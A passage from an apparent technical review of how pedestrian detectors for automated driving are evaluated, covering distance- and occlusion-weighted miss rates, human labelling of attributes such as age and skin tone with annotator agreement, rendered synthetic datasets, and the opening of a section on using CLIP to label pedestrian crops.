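| Scale error | False alarm centred on a pedestrian, but with a box of the wrong size | – |
| Localisation error | Other false alarm with an IoU of at least 0.25 with a pedestrian | – |
| Ghost detection | False alarm unrelated to any pedestrian | – |

The 190-pixel limit comes from a braking calculation for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The total distance is 22 metres, made up of 12 metres of braking, 4 metres travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, a 2-metre margin and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car.

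They then calculate a separate miss rate, the filtered miss rate, for each category of pedestrian. Its geometric mean over the usual nine thresholds is the filtered LAMR. In a second version, they set the nine thresholds using only ghost detections, because they consider a second box around a real pedestrian less disruptive to a car than a box where there is no pedestrian.

They trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four designs of the part of the network that extracts image features. These are the averages, in per cent:

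| Design | LAMR, reasonable | Filtered, background | Filtered, foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The headline score closely follows the background column, which is unsurprising because the background contains more than three times as many visible people as the foreground. FPN-ResNet-50 comes last on the headline score but second in the foreground, while MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last. In the final column, FPN-ResNet-50's 95% confidence interval (1.2 to 2.5) overlaps with the winner's (1.2 to 2.0). A developer who picked a detector by its headline score could therefore end up with one that is worse at detecting people close to the car.

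Feifel and colleagues also looked for a confidence threshold at which a detector misses nobody in the foreground. They found one for 37 of the 44 detectors, and the other seven missed one person each. At these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image, or about one for every two images. They chose the thresholds on the same 348 pedestrians they used to count misses, so the detectors could miss more people in new images. Even if a detector missed none of 348 new pedestrians, its true miss rate could still be almost 1%.

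The foreground category has two weaknesses. It uses pixel height in place of distance, so a child 1.1 metres tall and 20 metres away is about 135 pixels tall and counts as background, despite being within the braking distance. It also includes only clearly visible people, so someone stepping out from behind a van ten metres ahead can be classed as environmental occlusion, along with people half hidden at the far end of the street.

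### Weighting pedestrians by distance

A simulator can supply each pedestrian's true distance from the camera. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to place pedestrians 2 to 120 metres away on a single map with constant weather. They trained DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns a category to every pixel, on 3,450 images and tested it on 1,196 pedestrians in 486 other images. The average intersection over union (IoU) between predicted and true pedestrian pixels fell roughly linearly with distance. Part of this drop probably comes from the metric itself, since a one-pixel error along the outline lowers IoU more for a small figure than for a large one.

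An average over all distances hides this trend, so Lyssenko and colleagues propose reporting the greatest distance up to which every pedestrian in the test set reaches a required IoU of δ. This distance was 33 metres at δ = 0.5 and 54 metres at δ = 0.15. Engineers can compare these distances directly with a braking distance, which they can't do with a LAMR of 9%.

However, the score depends entirely on the worst case. One badly segmented pedestrian at 12 metres would lower it to 12 metres, even if the other 1,195 were segmented perfectly. Labelling errors have the same effect. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier near 52 metres to a box that contained two people at very different distances. The network had detected the pedestrian.

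The argument for giving nearby pedestrians more weight is that a car has to react to them first, and a miss far away can still be corrected in later frames. Dollár and colleagues instead regard the medium band, from 30 to 80 pixels, as the most important. In their images, a person 80 pixels tall is about 22 metres away, which leaves only 1.5 seconds at 55 km/h. They consider this possibly too late to warn a driver.

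Feifel and colleagues put their foreground limit at almost the same distance, 22 metres, but for a car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes automatically. At 55 km/h, their formula gives a limit of 53 metres. An adult at that distance is about 79 pixels tall in CityPersons, so many people in Feifel's background category would become critical. The right weights therefore depend on the car's speed and on whether a person or a computer applies the brakes. They also depend on the pedestrian's direction, since someone walking away from the road at 15 metres is in less danger than someone stepping into it at 35 metres. Lyssenko and colleagues treat distance only as a first approximation and suggest time to collision as a later refinement.

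### Whether the headline score should leave people out

The original reasons for the reasonable subset were practical. Human annotators have trouble recognising pedestrians shorter than 30 pixels, so a recorded miss may be an error in the ground truth. The sixteen detectors also scored between 93 and 99% on the heavily occluded group, which gave little indication of which was better.

The first reason still holds for very small figures, most of which are far away, but it doesn't justify a fixed limit of 50 pixels for every camera. A limit based on stopping distance and the height of a small child would be easier to defend, and developers could recalculate it for each vehicle.

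The case for leaving out hidden pedestrians is much weaker, because they are common. In Caltech, about 70% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden in one or more frames, and in CityPersons fewer than 30% are fully visible. Hidden pedestrians can also be very close to the car, and the results on EuroCity Persons show that detectors now find enough of them for the scores to be informative.

Leaving heavily occluded pedestrians out of the headline score also affects what developers build. Braun and colleagues trained one version of Faster R-CNN only on people who were at most 40% hidden, and another on people up to 80% hidden. The first had a slightly better log-average miss rate (lower is better) on the reasonable subset, 7.3% against 8.1%, but a much worse one on occluded pedestrians, 52.0% against 33.9%. A team that looked only at the headline score would choose the first detector, despite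 its 18-point higher miss rate on occluded pedestrians.

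## Labelling attributes by hand: agreement, ambiguity and cost

A program can calculate a pedestrian's height from an existing box, but someone has to look at the image to record clothing, age or pose. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used a typical procedure to label skin tone in the BDD100k driving images:

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the image along the edges of the box.
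2. Show the crop to an annotator with one question and a fixed set of answers. Here the answers were lighter skin, darker skin, impossible to tell, and not a person.
3. Put the same question to three people who work separately. Wilson and colleagues recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.
4. Keep an answer if at least two of the three chose it, and otherwise discard the pedestrian.

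"Impossible to tell" gives annotators an alternative to guessing, and "not a person" catches mistakes in the original boxes.

Cropping removes surroundings that can contain useful clues, such as an adult whose presence makes it easier to recognise a child. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues instead showed annotators the whole image with a zoom function. In this project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, annotators labelled age, sex, skin tone, means of transport and group membership for more than 90,000 people in six street datasets.

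Before the main work began, the five annotators and a coordinator labelled a small set of images together. Each annotator wrote their answers on paper, and the group then compared and discussed them. The answers became more alike during the session, and the team turned the agreed rules into written guidelines. Annotators were to mark someone as a child only if they were clearly a child, up to about age 12, and to judge skin tone from exposed areas such as hands, neck and ankles.

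Some projects use only one annotator. For *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), the author labelled all the pedestrians alone. This is cheap, but nobody can tell how often another person would have chosen different labels.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pedestrians for whom two annotators give the same answer. It can look high just because one answer is very common. Suppose two annotators each sort 1,000 pedestrians into adults and children:

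| | B answers "adult" | B answers "child" |
|---|---|---|
| A answers "adult" | 940 | 25 |
| A answers "child" | 25 | 10 |

The annotators agree on whether a pedestrian is a child in 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%. But of the 60 pedestrians that at least one annotator labelled as a child, they agree on only ten.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

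Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random but used each answer as often as they actually did. Each annotator answered "adult" 96.5% of the time and "child" 3.5% of the time, so pₑ = 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.932. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

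Low agreement on a rare answer can badly distort a slice. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pedestrians with 100 children, an annotator who mistakes 1% of the adults for children adds 99 adults to the "child" slice. If the detector misses 40% of children and 20% of adults, the slice's measured miss rate will be about 30%, which halves the apparent gap between children and adults.

### What people can judge

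The Joint Research Centre's five annotators all labelled a shared set of about 5,800 people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The last column gives the range of "unknown" answers across the six complete datasets.

| Attribute | Agreement | Kappa | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of transport | 95.0% | 0.84 | 2–6% |
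| Sex | 76.3% | 0.62 | 8–22% |
| Skin tone | 73.5% | 0.49 | 7–48% |
| Age (child or adult) | 94.7% | 0.42 | 1–6% |

Age and means of transport have almost the same raw agreement, but kappa is only half as high for age because over 90% of the people are adults. All five annotators chose an age but disagreed about it in only 50 cases. That is still a large number relative to the number of children, who make up only about 1% of the people in these datasets, or roughly 60 in a sample of this size.

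When annotators disagreed about a person's sex, they mostly disagreed about whether they could tell at all. All five gave the same answer for only 60% of people, but in the 3,617 cases where all five answered "male" or "female", they contradicted each other only 184 times (5%). A clearer rule on when to choose "unknown" would probably remove much of the disagreement. Skin tone was hardest to see in a set of cyclists filmed in Beijing in cold weather. Annotators marked it "unknown" for 48% of them, probably because clothing covered most of their skin.

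*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher values, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.87 for sex and 0.83 to 0.93 for age. Its two annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and discussed conflicts with an arbitrator. The figures aren't directly comparable, since kappa also depends on the number of possible answers and how common each one is, but they suggest that people can judge both attributes fairly well when the view is good.

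Small pedestrians are hard to label consistently. When Wilson and colleagues first labelled a random sample of pedestrians of all sizes, even the same annotator gave different answers for the same crop on different occasions. They blamed the many tiny crops and from then on used only boxes with an area of at least 10,000 pixels. A box of that area with CityPersons proportions holds a person about 156 pixels tall, about three times the minimum height in the "reasonable" subset.

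Darkness causes similar problems. Li and colleagues ended up with 13% fewer labels for sex than for age in CityPersons, which contains only daytime images, but 39% fewer in the night images of EuroCity Persons. Colour is also harder to judge in poor light. Fernández Llorca and colleagues did not label clothing, but their results for vehicles suggest how difficult this is. They cut the list of colours to eight after trials and told annotators to choose "unknown" in badly lit night scenes, but still got a kappa of only 0.64.

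Properties of the whole scene can be just as hard to judge. Li and colleagues wanted to separate rainy from dry images, but neither the two annotators nor the arbitrator could classify 1,856 of the 5,933, almost a third.

### Ambiguous pedestrians and detector scores

Sometimes people can't even agree on whether a box contains a person. Scholz (2024) studied such cases in *Garbage in, Garbage out*, a bachelor's thesis at Offenburg University. He did the work at Quality Match, a company that checks image annotations and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

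For the study, a labelling company drew new boxes in 6,000 of the EuroCity Persons training images. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each box, such as "Is the object in the box a human being?", and could also choose "can't solve". Five people answered each question, and up to five more did if the first five did not all agree. The annotators also found 4,942 people whom the labelling company had missed.

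Scholz turned the answers into an ambiguity score:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − c/n) · 2 · |p − 0.5|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *c* the number of "can't solve" answers, and *p* the share of "yes" among the remaining answers. The score is 0 if everyone says "yes" or everyone says "no", and 1 if the votes are evenly split or nobody can answer. With six "yes", two "no" and two "can't solve", *p* is 0.75 and the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

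Paying people to check the whole dataset would have cost too much, so a neural network trained on the answers for the 6,000 images predicted how people would vote on the rest. After inspecting many examples, Scholz chose a limit of 0.65. By this standard, 8.6% of the training boxes and 7.3% of the validation boxes were ambiguous.

He then trained the same detector twice, once on all the boxes and once without the ambiguous ones, and tested both versions on the original validation images:

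| Training data | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 18,352 | 3,001 | 2,929 |
| Without ambiguous boxes | 17,701 | 3,652 | 1,982 |

Without the ambiguous boxes, the detector produced a third fewer false alarms but missed 22% more pedestrians. Its log-average miss rate still improved slightly on every subset except occluded pedestrians. On the subset covering all pedestrians, the improvement was only 0.3 percentage points, which could be random variation between training runs.

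The extra misses are unsurprising, because many ambiguous boxes contain a real person who is hard to see, such as someone behind a parked car with only their head visible. When Scholz also excluded the most ambiguous 15% of boxes from the test, the version trained without ambiguous boxes did better on occluded pedestrians too. However, this test left out many of the people who are hardest to detect.

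Some apparent detector errors are labelling errors. Annotators reviewed the mistakes of both versions and found that about 100 false alarms from each were real people without a box, while 193 misses were boxes in which hardly anyone could make out a person. Correcting both kinds of labelling error changed the log-average miss rate by at most 1.2 points. That is a small change for one detector, but Scholz estimates that on a close leaderboard such errors could move an entry by eight places in the most extreme case.

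The annotators also disagreed with the dataset's occlusion level for about a quarter of the missed pedestrians. They usually chose a neighbouring level, but each change moves a person into a different slice. Among missed pedestrians recorded as neither occluded nor cut off by the image edge, the annotators judged 8.7% to be more than 40% hidden.

### Leaving out unclear pedestrians

Wilson and colleagues found 4,979 pedestrians in the BDD100k training images that were large enough to label. A majority of annotators agreed on lighter or darker skin for 3,513 of them, and the other 29% were excluded. The researchers themselves labelled 487 more people from the validation images, bringing the total to 4,000, less than 4% of the roughly 110,000 people in the two sets.

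Fernández Llorca and colleagues accepted smaller boxes, with an area of at least 6,000 pixels. Only about a fifth of the people in their six datasets met this minimum, and many of those were recorded as "unknown" for sex or skin tone.

Results from such labels apply only to people who are close and easy to see. They can also hide a real gap if annotators and detectors have trouble with the same people. Take an invented night-time test set in which the detector misses 10% of the clear pedestrians and 50% of the unclear ones:

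| Clothing | Pedestrians | Unclear | Miss rate, everyone | Miss rate, clear only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1,000 | 400 | 26% | 10% |
| Bright | 1,000 | 100 | 14% | 10% |

Detectors are almost twice as likely to miss people in dark clothing, but the gap disappears if researchers exclude everyone whose clothing is too unclear for annotators to judge. Excluding people could also exaggerate a gap if the unclear cases were distributed differently.

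Researchers can't recover the missing clothing labels, but they can report the miss rate for "unclear" as a separate slice. In this example it would be 50%, a strong sign that the comparison leaves out the most difficult cases.

Exclusion also affects conclusions about who is in a dataset. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found more men than women in all six datasets, and the difference was largest in those with few "unknown" answers. They suspect that the majority of men in the datasets with more "unknown" answers may be larger than the labels indicate, although the datasets also come from different cities, which could explain some of the variation.

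### Perceived and self-reported attributes

An annotator who labels a stranger's sex, age or skin tone records only an impression. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing image models for bias, therefore uses the terms "perceived gender presentation", "perceived age group" and "perceived skin tone". For skin tone, it uses the ten-step Monk scale instead of the Fitzpatrick scale. Doctors developed the Fitzpatrick scale to predict sunburn, and it distinguishes poorly between darker tones. Wilson and colleagues had grouped its six types into two groups of three. Finer scales describe people better but are harder to apply to a small figure in a street.

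Sony AI avoided most of this guesswork in its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair and pose (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Annotators supplied only what is visible in the image, such as body outlines and head pose.

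Self-reported attributes can also be unreliable. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony can't verify details such as age and pronouns, so it takes them at face value. Some people may also have submitted photographs of others to earn the fee, and the team removed 3,848 images on suspicion of this.

FHIBE is also a poor substitute for street images. It contains no children, and most people in it are close to the camera and near the centre of the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that models often scored better on it than on images collected from the web.

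Perceived attributes are often more useful for explaining why a detector misses someone, because the detector has only the pixels. But to find out whether it works equally well for older and younger people, researchers need to know their real ages. FHIBE partly covers both uses by recording natural and apparent skin tone separately.

### Legal and ethical limits

People filmed by a passing car have not consented to annotators classifying their skin tone or sex. Xiang and colleagues warn that guessing these attributes can reinforce stereotypes, and that wrong guesses can hurt people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues allowed annotators to answer "unknown" whenever they felt they were relying on a stereotype.

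Sony designed its consent forms to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. If they do, Sony has to remove their images and ask users to delete the old version. The company classes age, ancestry, nationality, pronouns and skin tone as sensitive data. It did not accept participants living in mainland China or in four US states, including Illinois and Texas, presumably for legal reasons.

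Another concern is that developers could use the labels to train programs that classify people. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), which added labels for perceived age and gender to a large public image collection, opposes this use. FHIBE's terms forbid users to infer sensitive traits from its images. This makes it harder to automate the labelling of these attributes.

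Without labels for sensitive attributes, nobody can check whether a detector misses some groups more often than others. Such checks don't require names or faces. A carmaker could restrict access to the labels, keep them separate from the images and publish only the miss rates.

### What labelling costs

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets of people and found cost information for only one of them. To build FHIBE, Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, plus around $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It published only 10,318 of the images, so the total comes to about $74 per published image, excluding the work of 25 staff. Most of the money went on finding participants, obtaining their consent and checking the submissions, so labelling existing street images should cost far less.

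If three annotators each judge eight attributes for 30,000 pedestrians, they give 30,000 × 8 × 3 = 720,000 answers. At an assumed five seconds per answer, the labelling takes 1,000 hours. With ten annotators, the number Scholz used for disputed boxes, it would take about 3,333 hours. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider human labelling of large datasets often too expensive and slow to be practical, and use CLIP instead.

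Collecting a third answer only when the first two annotators disagree saves time without changing the final labels, because a third answer can't change the majority when the first two agree. If they agree 80% of the time, each question takes 2.2 answers on average, and the total falls to 733 hours.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues had all five annotators label about 6% of the people and only one annotator label each of the rest. Labelling the 30,000 pedestrians this way would take about 413 hours. Comparing the five annotators' labels shows how reliable the labelling is, but individual mistakes go uncorrected where only one annotator labelled a person.

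Developers can save even more by labelling every miss but only a random sample of the hits. Suppose a detector misses 3,000 of the 30,000 pedestrians. Labelling these and 3,000 of the 27,000 hits takes 200 hours with three annotators. Each labelled hit then has to count nine times, because it represents nine real ones:

| Clothing | Labelled misses | Labelled hits | Estimated hits | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
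| Dark | 900 | 300 | 2,700 | 25% |
| Bright | 2,100 | 2,700 | 24,300 | 8% |

Without the weighting, the miss rate for dark clothing would appear to be 900 / 1,200 = 75%. Sampling also adds some uncertainty. The 95% range for the 25% figure is about 23 to 27%, but for a rare combination with only three sampled hits, the range would be so wide that the estimate would be almost useless.

Annotators should not know which pedestrians the detector missed, since this could influence their answers. The saving also shrinks with every new detector, because it will miss different people, many of whom have no labels yet.

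## Rendered street scenes that carry their own labels

A computer-generated street scene starts as a list of objects, each with a 3D model, a position and an orientation. A rendering program calculates the image from this list. The labels come from it too, so nobody has to judge a pedestrian's age or coat colour by eye. Once a developer has recorded that a figure is a child in a green shirt, every image of that figure has both labels, along with its exact distance from the camera.

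The program can also measure how much of a person is hidden. It renders the figure alone and then with the rest of the scene, and compares the pixel counts. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) includes a sample record of a pedestrian about 70 metres away. The whole figure would cover 315 pixels, but only 6 are visible, so the occlusion ratio is 309 / 315, or 98%.

### Getting attributes out of CARLA

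Lyssenko and colleagues tested detection at different distances in the driving simulator CARLA. Version 0.9.11 of CARLA could mark all the pedestrian pixels in an image, but it couldn't show which figure each pixel belonged to. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) added a sensor that does this in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*. They developed it as part of their work for KI Absicherung and published the code.

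The sensor is based on CARLA's simulated radar. For each image, it sends out 200,000 rays across the camera's field of view and records the pedestrians they hit. Each pedestrian has an ID number that identifies its 3D model, which is used to look up its gender, age, skin colour, shirt colour and trouser colour. The sensor saves these with the pedestrian's position, the angle of the sun and the density of the fog. If only a few pixels of a person are visible, all the rays may miss them, so some heavily hidden pedestrians are missing from the attribute table.

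The researchers filled a small virtual town with 150 pedestrians and 30 vehicles, drove a car through it and saved 10,099 images. They trained DeepLabv3+, the network that Lyssenko and colleagues also used, on 7,394 of these. To reduce the influence of chance, they trained it five times with different random starting values. They then rendered test scenes with a single pedestrian.

In the first test, Gannamaneni and colleagues moved one figure around the street, between 10 and 35 metres ahead of the car. The network's IoU dropped when the figure stood six or more metres to the right, which is the lopsided pattern the Lamarr Institute describes. The researchers suggest the ground may be the reason, since the figure stood on grass there, while pedestrians in the training images were mostly on pavements and crossings.

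For the second test, they kept the position fixed at 12 metres straight ahead and swapped in each of CARLA's 26 figures, 20 adults and six children. The scores differed considerably, and most of the white-skinned figures did worse than the brown or tanned ones. The obvious suspicion was that the weak figures had been rare in training, but the counts did not support this:

- Figure 26, an adult, was common in the training images and scored high.
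- Figure 8 was much rarer but scored about the same.
- Figure 12, a child, was as common as figure 26 but scored lower.

Size may explain the result for children, since CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults and cover fewer pixels at the same distance. The label "child" would then predict misses without age being the cause.

The third test repeated the second at night. The training images contained no night scenes. Every figure scored lower than by day, even though all of them stood under a streetlight, and the IoU for children was consistently below 5%. The drop varied between figures. Figure 15, for example, had scored well by day but dropped more than figures 4 and 26.

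The detector therefore did much worse under a condition missing from training, but how often each figure appeared explained little of its performance. This matters because developers often try to fix a weak slice by collecting more examples of it. However, the researchers only compared 26 figures that differ in many ways, and did not change the mix of figures and retrain the network. They also warn against adding failed test scenes to the training data, because retesting on those scenes would then prove nothing.

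### Telling pedestrians apart in a crowd

Gannamaneni and colleagues calculated each pedestrian's IoU inside a rectangular crop, which can give wrong results when people overlap. Lyssenko and colleagues had the same problem with distances, when a box containing two people produced an outlier. In a second paper, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, solve it by assigning every pedestrian pixel to one figure:

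1. Read the pixel's depth from CARLA's depth sensor, for example 20 metres.
2. Calculate the point in space that the pixel shows. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 300 columns to the right of the image centre shows a point 20 × 300 / 1,000 = 6 metres to the right of the camera's axis.
3. Convert this point into the simulated town's coordinates, and then into coordinates centred on a figure.
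4. If the point lies inside the figure's 3D box, assign the pixel to that figure.

The method works as long as no two 3D boxes overlap, so it can't separate people who are hugging.

The group, most of whom worked at Bosch, used it to label 6,532 images from one virtual town. Fewer than half of the images contain pedestrians, but some have up to 21. For each pedestrian, the group compared the median depth of the person's own pixels with the median depth of all pedestrian pixels in the box. The two medians differed by more than 20 metres for several people. In one case, a person 36 metres away was mostly hidden behind someone at about 15 metres, and the box median was 15 metres for both. Using the mean instead gave about 25 metres, but added more noise elsewhere.

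Most of these errors make pedestrians appear closer than they are. If the detector overlooks the person at 36 metres, the attribute table will show a miss at 15 metres, which is much more alarming. Such errors would make a detector look especially bad at finding people who are both close and occluded.

Some newer datasets come with individual labels from the start. AITHENA's *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan* (2025), which shows a pedestrian crossing in front of a vehicle, adds a unique ID for each object to the usual KITTI format.

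### SynPeDS and VALERIE22

CARLA runs on a game engine, which simplifies light and shadow so that it can produce images quickly. The KI Absicherung project wanted more realistic images and more control over their content. According to the German Aerospace Center's final report on the project, one subproject built the tools that turned a formal description of a traffic scene into images with metadata. Partners could request scenes, and a working group combined and ranked the requests.

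Stauner, Blank and colleagues from BMW, Bosch, Intel, Opel, ZF and other partners present the resulting dataset in *SynPeDS* (2022). They rendered the images with two pipelines, one that runs in real time and one that simulates the physics of light. Every image has 2D and 3D boxes and pixel labels for categories and individual objects. Some also have labels for pose and body parts, or matching laser-scanner data. The metadata describe the pedestrians and their surroundings, and certain scenes systematically vary conditions that the project considered dangerous or difficult. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias.

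The project produced its data in batches called tranches, which Grau and Hagn treat as subsets of SynPeDS, each from a different stage of development. A project paper that reports results for "tranche 3" is therefore based on only part of what is now called SynPeDS, and papers based on different tranches may have tested on quite different pedestrians. In 2023, Grau and Hagn wrote that the dataset was still being prepared for release.

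Their own dataset, VALERIE22, also came out of KI Absicherung and is available on Hugging Face. Intel's program first generates a street, then adds buildings, cars, trees and people according to rules about density and location. One group of sequences combines 150 street widths with seven pavement settings and different times of day. Cycles, the physically based renderer in the free 3D software Blender, produces the images. Another step adds noise, blur and coloured fringes to imitate the cameras used for Cityscapes, the real street images on which CityPersons is based. VALERIE22 includes each image with and without these effects, so researchers can test how much the effects matter.

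| Dataset | Rendering | Size | Information on each pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA data of Gannamaneni and colleagues | Game engine | 10,099 images, plus special tests | Figure, position, age, gender, skin and clothing colour |
| CARLA data of Lyssenko and colleagues | Game engine | 6,532 images | Own pixels, distance |
| SynPeDS | Real-time and physically based | At least four tranches | Own pixels, boxes, semantic properties, in part pose and body parts |
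| VALERIE22 | Physically based | Eight groups of sequences | Own pixels, boxes, figure, position, distance, occlusion, contrast, brightness |

VALERIE22 records which object hides a person, but not the person's age or clothing. Each pedestrian has the ID of a 3D model, but the release doesn't include the database that describes the models. Users who need these attributes have to determine them by looking at the rendered pedestrians.

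Annotators only have to label each person model once. One version of Intel's generator had about 180 person models. Labelling them for eight attributes with three annotators would take about six hours, compared with an estimated 1,000 hours for 30,000 pedestrians in real images.

### Rendering the same scene again

A simulator can also change one property and leave everything else alone. Suppose developers render 1,000 scenes twice, once with the pedestrian in a bright coat and once in a dark one, and get these invented results:

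| | Found in dark coat | Missed in dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| Found in bright coat | 820 | 90 |
| Missed in bright coat | 20 | 70 |

The miss rate is 9% for bright coats and 16% for dark ones. Since the street, the distance and the pose are identical, the coat must be responsible for the difference of 7 percentage points. In 70 scenes in the table, the detector fails with either coat, so those scenes must have some other problem. In 20 scenes the dark coat helps, perhaps because the person stands in front of a white wall. Real images can't provide such pairs, because nobody can photograph the same moment twice with different clothes.

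Rendering can vary the camera while keeping the scene the same. Parallel Domain's *Open Synthetic Dataset for Improving Cyclist Detection* contains 375 driving scenes, each rendered for two camera setups, one matching KITTI and the other matching nuImages, both collections of real street images.

In a larger experiment on occlusion, Intel's researchers used their generator to render about 30,000 images, each showing one person in dark or bright clothes, at varying positions and orientations on the pavement and the road. They then tested two networks trained on Cityscapes. The one built with Detectron2 stayed stable until about 35% of the person was hidden, while DeepLabv3+ started to decline at about 15%. Results for individual images varied widely around these trends, partly because sunlight, shadows and the person's orientation also changed. The experiment is therefore less conclusive about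 any single property than a strict pairwise comparison.

In another test, the researchers rendered 2,640 images and counted only pedestrians who should have been easy to find: those at least a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the image, and less than 25% hidden. A detector trained on synthetic images still missed six of the figures at least some of the time. It never found a doctor in white hospital clothes, and it often overlooked a man and a woman in traditional Arab dress. The researchers suspected that the training images lacked such clothes. That explanation would fit the night-time results in CARLA, but they inferred it from the misses.

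The number of images rises quickly when several properties change together. With five properties and ten values for each, changing one at a time from a starting scene takes 46 images, but covering every combination takes 100,000. Intel's images took 10 to 15 minutes each to render. At 12.5 minutes, a single server would need less than ten hours for the 46 images and almost two and a half years for the full set. Changing one property at a time can miss important combinations, though, such as dark clothing that causes problems only at night.

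### A small cast on an artificial street

A simulator can produce any number of images, but they may all show the same few people. CARLA has six child figures, so even 10,000 pictures of children would show only those six. AI Sweden's *smirk and moresmirk datasets* contain only eight pedestrian figures, including one woman in business casual clothes. If a detector misses her, the reason could be her clothes, hair or build, and more images of her won't show which. Statistical matching can separate the effects of some attributes, but not of two that always occur in the same figure.

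Grau and Hagn measured how much the variety of training data matters. They trained DeepLabv3+ on successive parts of VALERIE22 and SynPeDS and tested it on people in real Cityscapes images. Performance improved as the number of different human figures increased. With all of VALERIE22, the network was less than 1% worse at recognising people than one trained on Cityscapes. Adding more images of the same figures and objects did not reliably help, and performance fell with the fourth part of SynPeDS. Grau and Hagn link this drop to a strong bias in where pedestrians appear in that part.

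Pedestrian placement had already caused problems in the third tranche, where most pedestrians stood in narrow bands along the pavements, while people in Cityscapes are spread more widely. A network trained on this tranche labelled the ground under a pedestrian as pavement even when the person was standing in the road. A test set with the same bias would contain too few people in front of the car, where a miss is most dangerous.

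Simulated people also behave oddly. *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving* (2024) points out that CARLA has no model of pedestrian behaviour. For that study's 3,181 sequences, the researchers chose each walk's start and end points by hand and showed only one pedestrian at a time. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) lists similar faults in several well-known synthetic datasets. Unnatural behaviour is a bigger problem for programs that predict where someone will walk than for detectors that look at single images, but it still affects a detector if the simulated people never bend down, run or walk in groups.

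Realistic scenes take a lot of modelling work. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation company dSPACE's work in KI Data Tooling, a sister project of KI Absicherung. Before the project, dSPACE modelled most surroundings by hand and reused a few models in many scenes. With new software that generates buildings, fences and plants, it rebuilt a real crossing in Aschaffenburg in five days. Staff still had to pick the pedestrians by hand from an existing library, so the figures only resembled the people in the original recordings.

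Perfect labels can also distort a comparison. Hemion and colleagues examined Virtual KITTI, a rendered copy of some KITTI scenes, and found boxes around cars that nobody could recognise. When they kept only the objects labelled in both versions, the detector's scores on real and rendered images were closer in several scenes. The pedestrian with six visible pixels is a similar case, so rendered test sets need a minimum visible size too.

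### Images from generative models

A generative model, which learns to produce images from examples, can add variety without a modeller building every object. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative network to create the surfaces of traffic signs and a renderer to produce the scene. The labels remain dependable because the renderer still determines which sign appears and where. The same method could give pedestrians more varied clothing, although fabric on a moving body is harder to imitate than a flat sign.

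Labels are less reliable when a model generates the whole street. The developer may ask for a child in a dark coat at the left kerb, or supply a map that marks which pixels should show a person. This input then serves as the label, but the image may show an adult, a lighter coat or a second person. A renderer avoids such mismatches because it calculates the image and the labels from the same 3D scene. An image generated from a text description has no such scene, so its labels also lack exact distances and occlusion ratios.

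Someone therefore has to check the generated images, which brings back much of the labelling work. A second model can do it faster, but it will make systematic errors of its own. If it rejects every image in which it can't find the requested pedestrian, it will also remove correct images of people who are hard to see, making the test easier than the developers intended.

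## CLIP and later vision-language models as annotators

Photographs of real streets have no scene file to supply labels, and paying people to label every pedestrian is expensive. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, can do much of the labelling automatically. It has two neural networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Many captions mention things like hats and beards, so CLIP can often recognise them without training on labelled pedestrians. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

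### How CLIP labels a crop

To label a pedestrian's age, for example, a program takes these steps:

1. Cut the pedestrian out of the image as a square, the shape CLIP works with.
2. Encode the crop.
3. Encode one sentence for each possible value, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person".
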